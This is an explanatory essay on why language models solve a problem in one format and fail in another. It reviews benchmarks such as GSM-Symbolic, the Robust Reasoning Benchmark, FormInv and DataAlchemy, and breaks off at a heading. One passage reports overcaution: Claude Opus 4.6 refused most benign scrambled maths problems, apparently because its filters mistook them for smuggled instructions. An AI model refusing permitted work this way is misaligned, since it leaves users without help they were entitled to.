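# Why language models solve a problem in one format and fail in another, and whether skill composition and grokking explain it

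## What counts as the same problem in a different format?

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text a user gives it. It may solve a problem in one format and fail on the same problem in another. A problem's format is how it is presented (its wording, notation, layout, language and the type of answer it calls for), as distinct from what the solver has to work out. Format generalization is solving a problem in a format that was absent or rare in training, given that the model solves it in a familiar one.

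Take one sum in four versions:

- 44 + 22 =
- forty-four plus twenty-two equals
- cuarenta y cuatro más veintidós es igual a
- Ana has 44 stamps and buys 22 more. How many stamps does she have now?

The two numbers, the operation and the answer, 66, stay the same in every version, while the characters and the language change. The last version, the stamps problem, doesn't name the operation, so the reader has to infer addition from "buys 22 more". That makes it slightly less clear that this version counts as "the same problem".

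The first three versions come from *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026). De Varda, Pandey and colleagues point out that a person who can compute 2 + 5 can also answer it in words, in any language they know, without relearning mathematics. The 13 models they tested did far worse on problems written in words than on problems written in digits.

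### How a language model works, in brief

Before a language model processes text, a fixed procedure cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, fragments or single characters. The cuts differ between models. Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) show in *1,729 vs. १७२९* that GPT-4o receives 922,436.38 in chunks (922, 436 and 38, with the punctuation between them), while Gemini 2.5 Pro receives every digit separately. Two versions of a problem that look interchangeable to a person can therefore reach the model as quite different sequences of tokens.

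The tokens pass through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen, each of which transforms the numbers that represent them. The model then assigns a probability to every possible next token. Next-token training adjusts the model's parameters so that the token that came next in the training text gets a higher probability. The model learns arithmetic only to the extent that arithmetic helps with that prediction.

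Developers then usually train the model further. In supervised fine-tuning, they supply example answers, which the model learns to reproduce. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Many models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the answer. A model can use these steps to turn an unfamiliar version of a problem into a familiar one before solving it.

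Test cases from the same source as the training data are in-distribution, and cases that differ from it in some stated way are out-of-distribution. For a small model trained only on sums of two-digit numbers written in numerals, a new sum of the same kind is in-distribution, the same sum written out in Spanish is out-of-distribution in notation, and a sum of ten-digit numbers is out-of-distribution in length. The line is blurrier for large general models, because an unusual format is often rare in their training data rather than absent. In the text corpora that Reddy and colleagues counted, the familiar digits 0 to 9 made up 72.4% of all digits on average, Bengali numerals 1.4% and Tamil numerals 0.1%.

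A skill is a procedure that one can test on its own, such as reading number words or adding two numbers. Skill composition means using two or more skills on one problem in a combination not seen in training. Grokking is a rise in accuracy on unseen cases long after the model has fit its training cases.

A circuit is the set of internal units and connections that a model uses for a given task. De Varda and colleagues approximate it by estimating how much each unit contributes to the model's answer and keeping the top 1%. They note that this identifies which units take part, but not what procedure they carry out.

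### Invariance

Write x for a problem, f(x) for the model's answer to it, and T for a change that affects only the presentation. Ideally the answer to T(x) equals the answer to x. Since T may change the form of the answer too, the comparison needs a conversion C that puts answers into one standard form:

C(f(T(x))) = C(f(x))

Without C, "66" and "sixty-six" would count as different answers. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (Atta-Duncan, 2026) uses a strict version of the condition. Each problem starts as a small program whose answer is an exact fraction, and a generator produces every version of the problem from that program. Nobody has to judge afterwards whether 3/4 L and 0.75 L are equivalent.

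A model can be invariant and still be wrong, as it would be if it answered 68 to all four versions of the stamp sum. This seems to be rare in practice, at least on simple quantities. The five systems Atta-Duncan tested gave consistent wrong answers on at most 0.3% of problems.

The equation also doesn't work for some answer types. If the new version is "True or false: 44 + 22 = 68", the correct reply is "false", which can't be converted into 66. We can still grade both answers, and the model should be right on T(x) exactly when it is right on x.

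Many systems choose each token partly at random, so f(x) can change even when x stays the same. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, separated this randomness from the effect of wording by comparing repeated answers to one wording with answers to different equivalent wordings. For the model Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, two answers to the same wording differed in correctness 6.6% of the time, and two answers to different wordings 17.2% of the time. Answers to different wordings differed more often in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test. So wording has an effect of its own, but if a study tests each version only once, some of the apparent sensitivity to format will be chance.

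### Four kinds of presentation change

A deliberate change of presentation that should leave the answer unchanged is called a perturbation. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, catalogues 68 of them in 11 families. For most purposes four groups are enough:

- Wording. "What is the capital of France?" becomes "Which city is France's capital?" Swapping the names of characters in a story problem belongs here as well.
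- Notation and language. "$5" becomes "5 dollars", a decimal becomes a fraction, digits become number words or the numerals of another script, English becomes Spanish.
- Layout. At the mild end is a doubled space. At the other end Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, reverse the letters of every word, write the problem in a zigzag across a grid, or alternate its words with those of a second problem.
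- Type of answer. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, turn one question into multiple-choice, true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended versions.

Some of these changes add work. Golikov and colleagues describe the difficulty as constant because they tell the model the decoding rule and check by program that the rule recovers the original text exactly. The mathematics does stay the same, but the difficulty of the whole task may not, because the model now has to decode the text before solving the problem, and a wrong answer could come from either step. Atta-Duncan's unit changes add a smaller step, a division by 100, because the text gives lengths in centimetres while the question still asks for metres.

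### Changes to the problem itself

Changing the numbers in a problem makes it a new problem with a new answer, so the invariance condition doesn't apply. The best-known example is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), which turned grade-school word problems into templates and varied the names, the values and the number of clauses. Only changing the names is a change of format in the sense above. Golikov and colleagues point out that when a model fails after the numbers change, we can't tell whether the error is in its reasoning or its arithmetic, which is a good reason to treat the other changes separately.

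Added irrelevant facts are harder to classify. Mirzadeh and colleagues also inserted a clause that looked relevant but had no bearing on the answer. It seems better to count such a distractor as a change to the problem, even though the answer stays the same, because the solver now has to decide which facts matter, and the original problem didn't test that. *AgentDiff* (2026) instead classes these insertions as changes in presentation, like spacing and capital letters, and *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) lists them alongside rephrasing and typos.

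Two problems can therefore have the same answer without being the same problem. *Beyond Surface Forms* provides the clearest demonstration. Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026) edit logic puzzles, for instance by changing "the blue book is to the right of the yellow book" to "to the left of", and use a solver program to keep only edits that leave the final answer unchanged. The edited puzzle may still require a different deduction.

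Making a problem longer or adding steps also changes more than its format. Success on inputs longer than those in training is called length generalization and has its own literature. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) still describes large jumps in length as difficult to achieve reliably. Reversing a problem, as *ReverseMath* (2026) does by giving the original answer and asking for one of the original inputs, also changes more than the format.

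### Counting failures

The flip rate measures how often a model answers a problem correctly in its original form and wrongly in the changed form. The denominator can be all problems or only those the model solved in the original form. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 problems right in the original wording, and after rewording, 15 of those 60 go wrong and 10 of the other 40 come right. The flip rate is 15% of all problems, or 25% of the problems the model had solved. *Fragile Reasoning* (Han, Rizk and Santosh, 2026) counts only flips from right to wrong, and its totals imply that it divides by all pairs of original and changed problems.

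Other papers use the same name for different quantities. Thatikonda and colleagues count changes in both directions over all problems, which gives 25 in 100 in this example. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) counts any changed answer, including one wrong answer replaced by another. If that happened on 12 more problems, the rate would be 37%. Accuracy would still fall by only five points, from 60 to 55, which hides how many answers changed. Tran reports a real example from a multiple-choice science test, where swapping in easily confused words barely affected any model's accuracy but changed around fifty of each model's answers.

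Counting flips between pairs of formats gets unwieldy when there are more than two formats. Liu and colleagues use two other rates. The any-format rate, which they call pass@4, is the share of problems that a model solves in at least one format. The all-format rate, which they call pass⁴, is the share it solves in every format. Dividing the all-format rate by the any-format rate gives cross-format robustness, which is the fraction of problems solved in at least one format that the model solves in all of them.

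Average accuracy can't show whether a model solves the same problems in every format. Two hypothetical models each attempt 100 problems in four formats: digits, English words, Spanish words and stories. Model A solves the same 50 problems in all four formats and never solves the rest. Model B solves problems 1 to 50 only in digits and English words, and problems 51 to 100 only in Spanish words and stories. Both models score 50% in every format.

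| | Accuracy in each format | Any-format rate | All-format rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Model B | 50% | 100% | 0% | 0 |

Models A and B have identical scores in each format, but they fail for different reasons. Model A can't solve some problems in any format, whereas Model B can solve every problem in at least one format, and its failures depend entirely on the format used. Even a flip rate could miss this difference if it compared only digits with English words, because Model B's result on each problem is the same in both.

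Real models show a less extreme version of this pattern. Faghih and colleagues varied only the wording of problems and compared 118 pairs of models with nearly equal average success. In about half of the pairs, one model more often solved a problem in at least one of five wordings, while the other more often solved it in all five.

Adding formats can only raise the any-format rate and lower the all-format rate, so figures from different sets of formats aren't comparable. A model that solves only one problem, but solves it in every format, also gets a ratio of 1. Guessing also inflates the any-format rate. Liu and colleagues count a format as solved when the model answers at least two of three paraphrases correctly. A model that guessed independently at random would pass half of the true/false items and about 16% of the four-option items, so it would count as solving roughly 58% of problems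 in at least one format. Such guessing lowers the ratio for reasons that have little to do with format.

### What could explain a failure

Suppose a model solves 44 + 22 when the problem is written in digits but fails when it is written in Spanish words. Five explanations are worth testing, and more than one may be true.

A model may fail at sums written in Spanish words because its training included few of them, in which case more varied training should help. Or it may already have the ability but not use it in the new format. A hint should then be enough to recover the answer, without further training.

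Under the composition explanation, the model can read Spanish number words and can add, but has not learned to do one and then the other. The test is to check each skill separately and then both together. This explanation is hard to distinguish from the previous one because a hint such as "convert to digits first" also supplies the missing combination.

The model may instead have memorised cases without learning a rule. If so, it should also fail on sums in the familiar format that were not in its training data. Grokking is relevant here because a model that has memorised cases sometimes learns the rule with longer training.

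The last possibility is faulty measurement. Rewriting a problem can change its answer. Human raters gave a sample of Liu and colleagues' rewritten versions an average score of 91.67% for keeping the intended answer. Scoring programs can also reject correct answers. Atta-Duncan's first scorer accepted 8.23e3 but not 8.23 × 10³, which caused most of an apparent collapse in scores across all five systems. After the scorer was corrected, Mistral Small 4 still fell from 98.0% to 69.9% when the inputs switched units, and 265 of its wrong answers were off by an exact power of ten.

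## How much accuracy is lost when a problem is re-presented?

Reported losses range from one or two percentage points to all of a model's accuracy. They vary partly because the models differ and partly because the tests do. Researchers have used "robustness" for changes as mild as replacing a name and as severe as writing the problem in a cipher. Several of the largest losses also turn out to be smaller after checking what was counted as an error.

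### Early results and a reanalysis

According to Golikov and colleagues, *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), an early source by McCoy, Yao and colleagues, demonstrates that performance depends heavily on how probable the text is, but tests only decoding, so the model recovers a text without then having to solve anything. An unusual format is improbable text almost by definition, so a model could lose accuracy on it even when it has every skill the problem needs. Comparing probable text with improbable text isn't strictly a format change, though, because the model has a different text to produce.

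Mirzadeh and colleagues built GSM-Symbolic from 100 questions in GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems. They turned each question into a template and generated 50 new versions of it, making 50 parallel tests of 100 questions each. They gave these tests to 25 models. Scores varied between tests, and most models did worse on the new questions than on the originals. The new questions had different numbers as well as different names. Only the change of names is a change of format, and the results don't show how much of the decline it caused.

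In ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov argue that the variation between parallel tests is about what chance would produce. If a model answers each question correctly with probability p, the number of correct answers out of N has a variance of

N × p × (1 − p)

Llama-3-8B got 74 of the 100 original questions right. If it has a 74% chance of getting each question right, the standard deviation over 100 questions is about 4.4 questions, so scores from 65% to 82% would not be surprising. Its scores on the 50 parallel tests ran from about 69% to 81%. The calculation assumes that a model sometimes makes arithmetic mistakes even when it has understood the question. Ivanova and colleagues confirmed this for two small models by giving them plain additions. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer and as the sums needed more carrying.

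Ivanova and colleagues also found a reason for the lower average on GSM-Symbolic. In the one template that Mirzadeh and colleagues print in full, a question about a box of toys, the original total was 62 and the answer was 14. The template draws the total from between 100 and 500 and the answer from between 85 and 200, so it can't generate the original question and always involves larger numbers. Ivanova and colleagues used their addition results to estimate how often a model would get all three operations in this template right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate was 82.1% with the published ranges and 86.6% with ranges that include the original values. The 4.5-point difference is close to the 5.9 points the model actually lost on GSM-Symbolic. For Llama-3-8B, the difference was only 0.8 points. One template isn't enough to determine how much of the decline on the whole benchmark comes from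 harder arithmetic, but for some models it could be most of it.

The steepest fall came from adding an irrelevant clause, which changes the problem itself. GPT-4o dropped from 94.9% to 63.0%. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a March 2026 rerun with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where most of the original team worked, had not released the clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones, 945 of them usable. Accuracy fell by nearly as much as in the original test. GPT-5.5 then checked the new clauses and judged only 117 to be irrelevant. On those, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, a drop statistically indistinguishable from zero.

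One rejected clause mentioned that three of a basketball player's three-pointers had later turned out to be two-pointers, so a careful reader might well subtract three points. The rerun used only 117 questions, too few to rule out a drop of a few points in accuracy, and a second model that did the same check agreed only loosely with the first. The clauses that survived the check may also be the easiest to ignore. Even so, ambiguous questions seem to explain the original collapse in accuracy better than an inability to reason does.

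### Scrambled text with the key supplied

The largest losses from changes that leave the problem itself alone come from the Robust Reasoning Benchmark. Golikov and colleagues built it from AIME 2024, the 30 problems of that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. They rewrote the problems in 13 ways:

- Three alter the vocabulary. One inserts "not not" before numbers and adjectives, another swaps words for their opposites and supplies a glossary, and another wraps words in meaningless labels.
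- Three mix the problem with a second one, by lines, by words or by single characters.
- Three reverse the order of the sentences, of the words, or of the letters within each word.
- Four write the text into a grid.

A fourteenth condition leaves the problem unchanged but puts it after other solved problems that fill 75% of the model's context window.

For the rewritten versions, the prompt includes the decoding rule and an instruction to restore the original text first. Reversing the letters of a formula can accidentally create a control code that deletes a character, so Golikov and colleagues added spaces to both the original and rewritten problems.

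Eight models were tested: three closed models, with eight attempts per problem, and five open ones, whose parameters anyone can download, with 16. Accuracy fell 7% on average for GPT-5.4, 10% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 41.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, 47% for Qwen3-30B and 55% for Nemotron-7B. Changes of vocabulary reduced accuracy relatively little for all the models. The open models lost most on reversed text and grids, and solved no problems under some transformations.

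| Transformation | Where the characters go | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal snake | Left to right on one row, right to left on the next | Gemini 3.1 Pro 98%, Qwen3-30B 16% |
| Vertical snake | Down one column, up the next | Gemini 3.1 Pro 65%, Qwen3-30B about 1% |
| Rail fence | In a zigzag over several rows, with dots in the gaps | Qwen3-30B 0%, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B 0% |
| Character interleaving | Alternating with the characters of a second problem | Qwen3-30B 0%, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B 0% |
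| Rectangle perimeter | Clockwise around the edge of a rectangle | Nemotron-7B 0% |

The horizontal and vertical snakes make the most informative comparison. They contain the same problem and the same characters, and their rules are equally simple to state. But a model receives a grid row by row, so in a grid 40 columns wide, consecutive letters of the problem are adjacent in the horizontal snake and about 40 characters apart in the vertical one. Gemini scored 33 points lower on the vertical snake, so layout can substantially reduce accuracy even for a model that does well on most of the benchmark.

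### Refusals, token limits and decoding errors

Claude's average loss looks closer to an open model's than to GPT-5.4's. Golikov and colleagues read its replies and found that it had refused the great majority of prompts that required manipulating symbols. They guess that its safety filters flagged scrambled text as an attempt to smuggle in forbidden instructions. A refusal is a failure for anyone who wanted the answer, but it doesn't show whether Claude could have restored the text and solved the problem, so the 41.7% figure shouldn't be used to rank its reasoning ability.

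Another possible fault is the limit of 32,000 tokens per reply, since a reply cut off there is scored as wrong. Nemotron-7B's replies averaged 27,000 tokens in the rectangle task, so many may have hit the limit before reaching an answer. Golikov and colleagues describe such replies as unproductive loops, in which case more space wouldn't have helped much. Qwen3-30B got about 1% right on the vertical snake, but most of its failures ended well within the limit. Its replies averaged 13,000 tokens, so at most about 40% of them can have reached 32,000.

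Decoding is the hardest factor to isolate, because a single misread digit in the restored text can spoil an otherwise correct solution. Golikov and colleagues conclude that the open models' reasoning is overfit to standard formatting, but they score only the final answer. Comparing the model's restored text with the original would show where the error arose. This would be easy, because a program can reverse every transformation exactly. Without that check, zero accuracy on the rail fence could reflect sound reasoning about a badly copied problem. They describe the decoding as trivial for a person with pen and paper, which was one of their design principles, but that is little evidence of how hard it is for a system that receives text in chunks.

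To test reasoning separately, one experiment gave the models several ordinary AIME problems in one prompt and scored only the last. Accuracy fell for all five open models and for Claude Opus 4.6, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro largely maintained theirs. Replies that ran out of space counted as correct, so the token limit can't explain the fall. It seems that a long stretch of earlier work in the same reply can lower accuracy even when the format doesn't change. This may account for some of the loss on scrambled problems, since the model writes out its decoding first. How much is unclear, because restoring one problem usually takes far less text than solving several.

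Familiarity with the original problems could also widen the gap. *VeRA* (2026) describes variants of AIME problems with different numbers, which changes the problems rather than their format. The edits to the 2024 and 2025 problems were about equally large (0.28 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1), yet accuracy fell twice as much for 2024. Models may have seen more of the 2024 problems in training and lost that advantage when the numbers changed. Or the 2024 variants may have been harder, since the size of an edit doesn't measure the difficulty it adds. If recall was involved, some of the drop on the Robust Reasoning Benchmark, which also uses the 2024 problems, comes from losing an advantage that the model had only on the published wording.

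### Ordinary rewording

*FormInv* (Thomas and Thomas, 2026) tested nine models on plain rewordings of theorems from Mathlib, a library of mathematics whose proofs have been checked by a program called Lean. The models were asked whether each statement was true, first in its standard wording and then in about six others, each made with a different kind of change. One kind turns comparisons round, so "√x ≥ 0" becomes "0 ≤ √x". Another replaces a term with its definition, so "prime" becomes "has exactly two positive divisors". The main test covered 50 theorems and a larger one covered 103.

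Which model did best depended on the kind of rewording. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 16.7% of the reversed comparisons wrong, while GPT-4o got none wrong. When definitions replaced terms, GPT-4o got 10% wrong and Sonnet 6%. Thomas and Thomas conclude that people who choose the kinds of rewording in a benchmark also determine how it ranks models, whether or not they mean to.

The principle is sound, but this example of it rests on very few theorems. Each family has at most one rewording per theorem, so at most 50 items, and the gap between 10% and 6% is at most two theorems. The gap on comparisons is between four and eight errors on one side and none on the other. Across all pairs of families, the agreement between rankings ranged from 0.06 to 0.84 on Kendall's τ, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. Thomas and Thomas advise caution about the lowest values, which involve the smallest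 families.

Their audit of the rewordings is more convincing. GPT-4o wrote the rewordings, and in one family it sometimes changed "if" to "if and only if". For example, it is a theorem that if k divides both m and n, then k divides m + n. With "if and only if" the statement is false, since 2 divides 3 + 5 but divides neither 3 nor 5. The benchmark then marks a model wrong for correctly answering "false". Human annotators checked 15 rewordings in this family and found the fault in seven. Removing those seven cut the models' error rate there from 22.2% to about 11%, so faulty rewordings accounted for about half of the apparent fragility in this family.

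Thomas and Thomas look for such faults by flagging any rewording that at least two-thirds of the models get wrong after getting the standard wording right. They also applied this method to MathCheck, an established benchmark of reworded mathematics problems, and found four faulty rewordings in 129 groups. Without them, GPT-4o fell from second to fourth among the four models compared, because it had been giving the answers that the faulty items marked correct. The method misses a faulty rewording if the correct answer stays the same. It also flags sound rewordings that confuse most models, so a person still has to read the flagged items.

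Tran directly measures how well each type of perturbation preserves meaning, and found two defects in his own software this way. He also warns that researchers usually write their own versions of the same perturbation, and that small differences between versions make robustness figures from separate papers hard to compare.

With the flagged rewordings removed, Thomas and Thomas looked at the 43 theorems that every model had answered correctly in standard wording. DeepSeek V3 got two of them (4.7%) wrong in at least one other wording, and Claude Haiku 4.5 got 18 (41.9%) wrong. These flip rates are higher than the loss on a typical rewording because a theorem counts as flipped if the model fails any one of its rewordings. If a model failed each of six rewordings 5% of the time, independently, about 26% of theorems would flip.

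Random variation in the models' answers explains little of this. Thomas and Thomas asked each question eight times, with some randomness in the replies, and counted a flip as systematic if the model got the rewording right in at most a quarter of the attempts. For Haiku, 37.5% of theorems flipped, and 35.4% flipped systematically.

It is less certain what a flip means, because all the theorems are true and so every flip is from "true" to "false". Thomas and Thomas also tested false statements that differed from the theorems in one small detail. Haiku wrongly accepted a reworded version of only 14.6% of the false statements it had correctly rejected, while its flip rate on the true ones was 39.6%. Haiku may misread the new wording, or it may be biased towards "false" whenever the wording is unusual. Models without a reasoning mode were also limited to 20 tokens per reply, enough to answer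 "true" or "false" but not to work anything out. Haiku might do considerably better if it could restate the theorem first.

Edits designed to make a model fail can produce much larger drops. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* gives an olympiad problem on which GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy fell from 70% to 20% after experts edited the problem without changing its answer. The experts used mathematical conventions and unstated assumptions, so their edits may change what a reader would reasonably take for granted. This is also a single problem, printed as an example of what such edits can do, so it doesn't show how often they succeed.

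### When the model already knows the format

In the opposite case, a format is so familiar that it gives the model extra help. ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other and applies it to a new grid. Language models receive the grids as lists of digits, with one digit for each colour. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that its prompts mention neither ARC nor any colours, yet Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Target is Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, which exactly matches the benchmark's colour code.

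Chollet and colleagues infer that the model's training data contained enough ARC material for it to recognise the puzzles from the layout of the digits. They believe this helps models solve the puzzles, but say they can't measure by how much. The colour names are evidence of exposure, but they don't show how much the score rose, because knowing that 3 means green doesn't solve a puzzle. One way to estimate the gain would be to reassign the digits at random, which leaves the pattern in each grid intact, and compare the scores.

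Changing the format of the same grids can also affect how a model reads them, before any reasoning starts. *How Modality Shapes Perception and Reasoning* (Wen, Wang and Bilal, 2025) presented ARC grids in four text formats and five image sizes, mainly to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked for a description of the grid instead of a solution. In one puzzle, with spaces between the digits, the model located all five isolated coloured cells correctly. With the digits run together in labelled rows, it put the green cell one column too far to the right. The best format scored about 8 points higher than the next best on the paper's measure of accuracy. When the model then had to carry out written instructions, the median similarity of its output to the correct grid was about 0.20 higher with text and image together than with text alone.

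These figures are rough because they come from only five puzzles. The misplaced cell is still a useful example, because a model that places it in the wrong column can follow the right rule perfectly and produce the wrong grid. A benchmark that scores only the final grid would count that as a reasoning failure.

### Which losses persist in strong models

Only the open models in the Robust Reasoning Benchmark collapse completely on scrambled text. Size alone does not explain this, since DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B has ten times as many parameters as Nemotron-7B and still scored zero on the rail fence. The open models also differ from GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in age and training. The strongest closed models have a narrower weakness. Gemini scored 65% on the vertical snake, which is far too low to be explained by chance over 240 attempts, though the errors may come entirely from failing to restore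 the text.

Ordinary rewording affects strong models less than weak ones, but not consistently. Comparing models from the same developer removes some of the other differences between them. In the repeated tests by Thomas and Thomas, Claude Haiku 4.5 had systematic flips on 35.4% of the theorems it knew, and the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 had them on 10.6%. The rates for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o were 10.6% and 8.5%, a difference too small to be meaningful with about 50 theorems. DeepSeek V3 had the lowest rate, 4.0%, but only Haiku clearly differed from the other models.

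Reasoning didn't remove the effect either. The reasoning models o4-mini and DeepSeek R1 flipped on 10.0% and 18.4% of the theorems they knew, although these figures come from single answers, and R1's rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 31%. On a separate set of 100 harder theorems, the same two models were the most consistent of the nine. Writing out intermediate steps may help mainly with theorems that the model can't answer at once.

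There is less evidence on newer models. *MAGENTA* (Leang, Li and colleagues, 2026) had one model paraphrase the 30 problems of AIME 2026 and another check that nothing essential had changed. K2-Horizon-375B fell from 90.0% to 86.7%, a net loss of one problem, and the much smaller K2-Horizon-7B fell from 80.0% to 70.0%, a net loss of three. Even if the smaller model lost three problems and gained none, a split that lopsided would occur by chance a quarter of the time. The results fit the idea that smaller models are more sensitive to wording, but the differences are too small to support it much.

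Leang and colleagues also ran both models inside a system that translates each answer into a formal statement, tries to prove it in Lean and, if it finds a mathematical error, has the model try the problem again. With this help, both models solved all 30 problems in either wording, so checking and retrying recovered any accuracy lost to the paraphrases.

Two of the strongest models in Leang and colleagues' comparison, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, solved every AIME 2026 problem in the original wording. Neither model was tested on the paraphrases, so the results don't show how much the newest closed models still depend on wording.

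## What does a model learn from a single format?

Companies rarely publish the training data of their large models, so when GPT-4o fails on a reworded theorem, outsiders can't check whether its training data included similar wording. Researchers can avoid this problem by training small models from scratch on data they generate themselves, because they then know exactly what the data contains and can leave out one thing at a time. The drawback is that the models and tasks are very simple.

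### DataAlchemy

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a setting of this kind called DataAlchemy. Each problem gives the model a short string of capital letters and the labels of the operations to carry out, usually two. F1 moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, wrapping from Z to A. F2 moves the first letter to the end of the string. The model has to write the string it gets after the first operation, which is its chain of thought, and then the answer.

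With F1 followed by F2, APPLE works out like this:

1. F1 turns APPLE into NCCYR.
2. F2 turns NCCYR into CCYRN, which is the answer.

Zhao and colleagues found that 100% of a model's replies were exactly right when the test used the same combinations of operations as training. They also trained a model on three combinations of the operations F1 and F2 (F1F1, F1F2 and F2F1) and tested it on the fourth, F2F2. Only 0.01% of its replies were exactly right, even though it had seen F2 in both positions during training.

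Scoring the written step and the answer separately gives a stranger picture:

| Combinations in training | Combination in the test | Written step correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1F1, F1F2, F2F1 | F2F2 | 100% | 0.01% |
| F1F2, F2F1, F2F2 | F1F1 | 100% | 0.01% |
| F1F2 | F2F1 | 0% | 100% |
| F2F1 | F1F2 | 0% | 100% |

In the first two rows, the model gets the first operation right and the second wrong. The training data may explain this. In the first row, every training problem that began with F2 continued with F1, so the model could get all of those right without reading the second label. If it does the same on F2F2, it correctly turns APPLE into PPLEA, but then produces CCYRN instead of PLEAP. Zhao and colleagues describe this as copying the most similar path from training, and one of the replies they print fits that description. A model trained only on F1F2 had to apply F1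 twice to HUSP. It correctly wrote UHFC, but then wrote the label F2, although the prompt said F1, and answered HFCU.

Even the 0.01% seems to be a coincidence. F1 and F2 both turn ANAN into NANA, so on strings like this the wrong operation gives the right answer. There are 26 such strings among the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, or 0.006%, which rounds to the reported 0.01%.

The last two rows show the opposite failure, which occurs because the two operations commute (their order doesn't affect the result). A model trained only on F1F2 that receives APPLE with F2F1 should first write PPLEA. Instead it writes NCCYR, as it did in training, and still arrives at the correct answer, CCYRN. If only answers were scored, this model would appear to generalize perfectly to a new order. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) argues that many reported successes at combining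 operations may be artefacts of benchmark design, and this is a simple example of how that can happen.

To remove the coincidence, Zhao and colleagues added F3, which reverses the string and doesn't commute with F2. Models trained on F2F3 and tested on F3F2, or the other way round, got no steps and no answers right. When training covered three of the four combinations of F2 and F3 and the test used F2F2 or F3F3, models got about 9% to 10% of answers right. That is more than the copying account predicts. On four-letter strings, shifting and reversing give the same result only when the second and fourth letters match, so copying alone should produce about 4%.

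Unfamiliar letters had much the same effect as unfamiliar combinations. One model trained on strings of letters from A to M had to move the letters in NNNQ by one position. It wrote AACE, using letters from its training range instead of rearranging the ones in the input.

### What the format tests changed

Zhao and colleagues also tested what they call format generalization. They took prompts with familiar operations and changed some of the tokens in four ways:

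- Insert adds a meaningless token that was absent from training.
- Delete removes a token.
- Modify replaces a token with a meaningless one.
- Hybrid mixes the other three.

Accuracy fell steadily as the noise level rose from 5% to 30%, and insertion reduced it the most. Changes to the letters and the operation labels affected accuracy much more than changes to the rest of the prompt.

Most of these changes probably don't present the same problem in a new format. Removing a letter from APPL leaves APL, which has a different answer. It's also shorter, and models trained on four-letter strings scored 0% on three-letter strings even without noise. Replacing a letter destroys information needed to solve the problem. Insertion comes closest to a change of format because it keeps all the original letters, but training gave the model no reason to learn to skip the extra token.

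Deleting an operation label changes the task. In Zhao and colleagues' example, one of the two labels is deleted, leaving the prompt AAAT followed by F1. They count NNNG as correct, which is the result of a single rotation, so the prompt is now a valid one-step problem. The model answered with five letters instead of four. But it had trained only on two-step problems, and in a separate test, two much larger models trained the same way got 0% on one-step problems with nothing deleted. The failure is therefore better evidence about the number of steps than about format.

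Changing the tokens outside the letters and labels did the least harm, and those tokens are the closest in this experiment to pure presentation. The experiment may therefore show more tolerance of format changes than its summary suggests. It also doesn't test a change equivalent to writing 44 as "forty-four". Such a test would be hard to include, because a model trained from scratch can't interpret a new notation unless its training connects the new symbols to the old ones.

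### Recovery, and the larger models

Zhao and colleagues repaired the failures on new operations with a very small amount of supervised fine-tuning on examples of those operations. Accuracy recovered quickly at a share of 0.015%, or about 70 examples if that is a share of all four-letter strings. They describe fine-tuning as a patch that widens the range of familiar cases without making the model reason in general.

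That description seems too dismissive for the operations. A model that stored its cases one by one couldn't generalize from 70 strings to hundreds of thousands, so this model must have learned, or already had, something that applies to strings in general. The description fits better for unfamiliar strings. Fine-tuning helped when the added strings were close to those in the test, but hardly at all once they were three edits apart.

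In a critical blog post, Sean Goedecke notes that the paper trains a small transformer, the standard design for language models, with about 600,000 parameters. A model that small might fail for reasons that don't apply to useful systems. But Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in models they trained with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters. They also fine-tuned two pretrained models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on DataAlchemy problems. Both models scored 100% on the combinations of operations they had trained on. On a new combination of familiar operations, LLaMA3-8B scored 8.52% and Qwen3-14B 0.01%, and both scored 0% when the test included an operation they hadn't seen. At a noise level of 5%, LLaMA3-8B fell to 32.3% and Qwen3-14B to 10.0%, and at 30% both scored about 1% or less.

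This makes small size an unlikely explanation, but it is weaker evidence about what the pretrained models could do with an unfamiliar format in ordinary use. The labels F1 and F2 meant nothing to them, and before fine-tuning the models answered at random. Fine-tuning then ran for 24,000 steps of 128 examples, or about three million examples in one rigid layout. A model could learn to reproduce that layout without using anything it already knew about alphabets or rotation. A prompt that explained the operations in words would be a fairer test of the pretrained model's own abilities. Zhao and colleagues also used only supervised fine-tuning, so their results don't cover composition after reinforcement learning.

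### The bound

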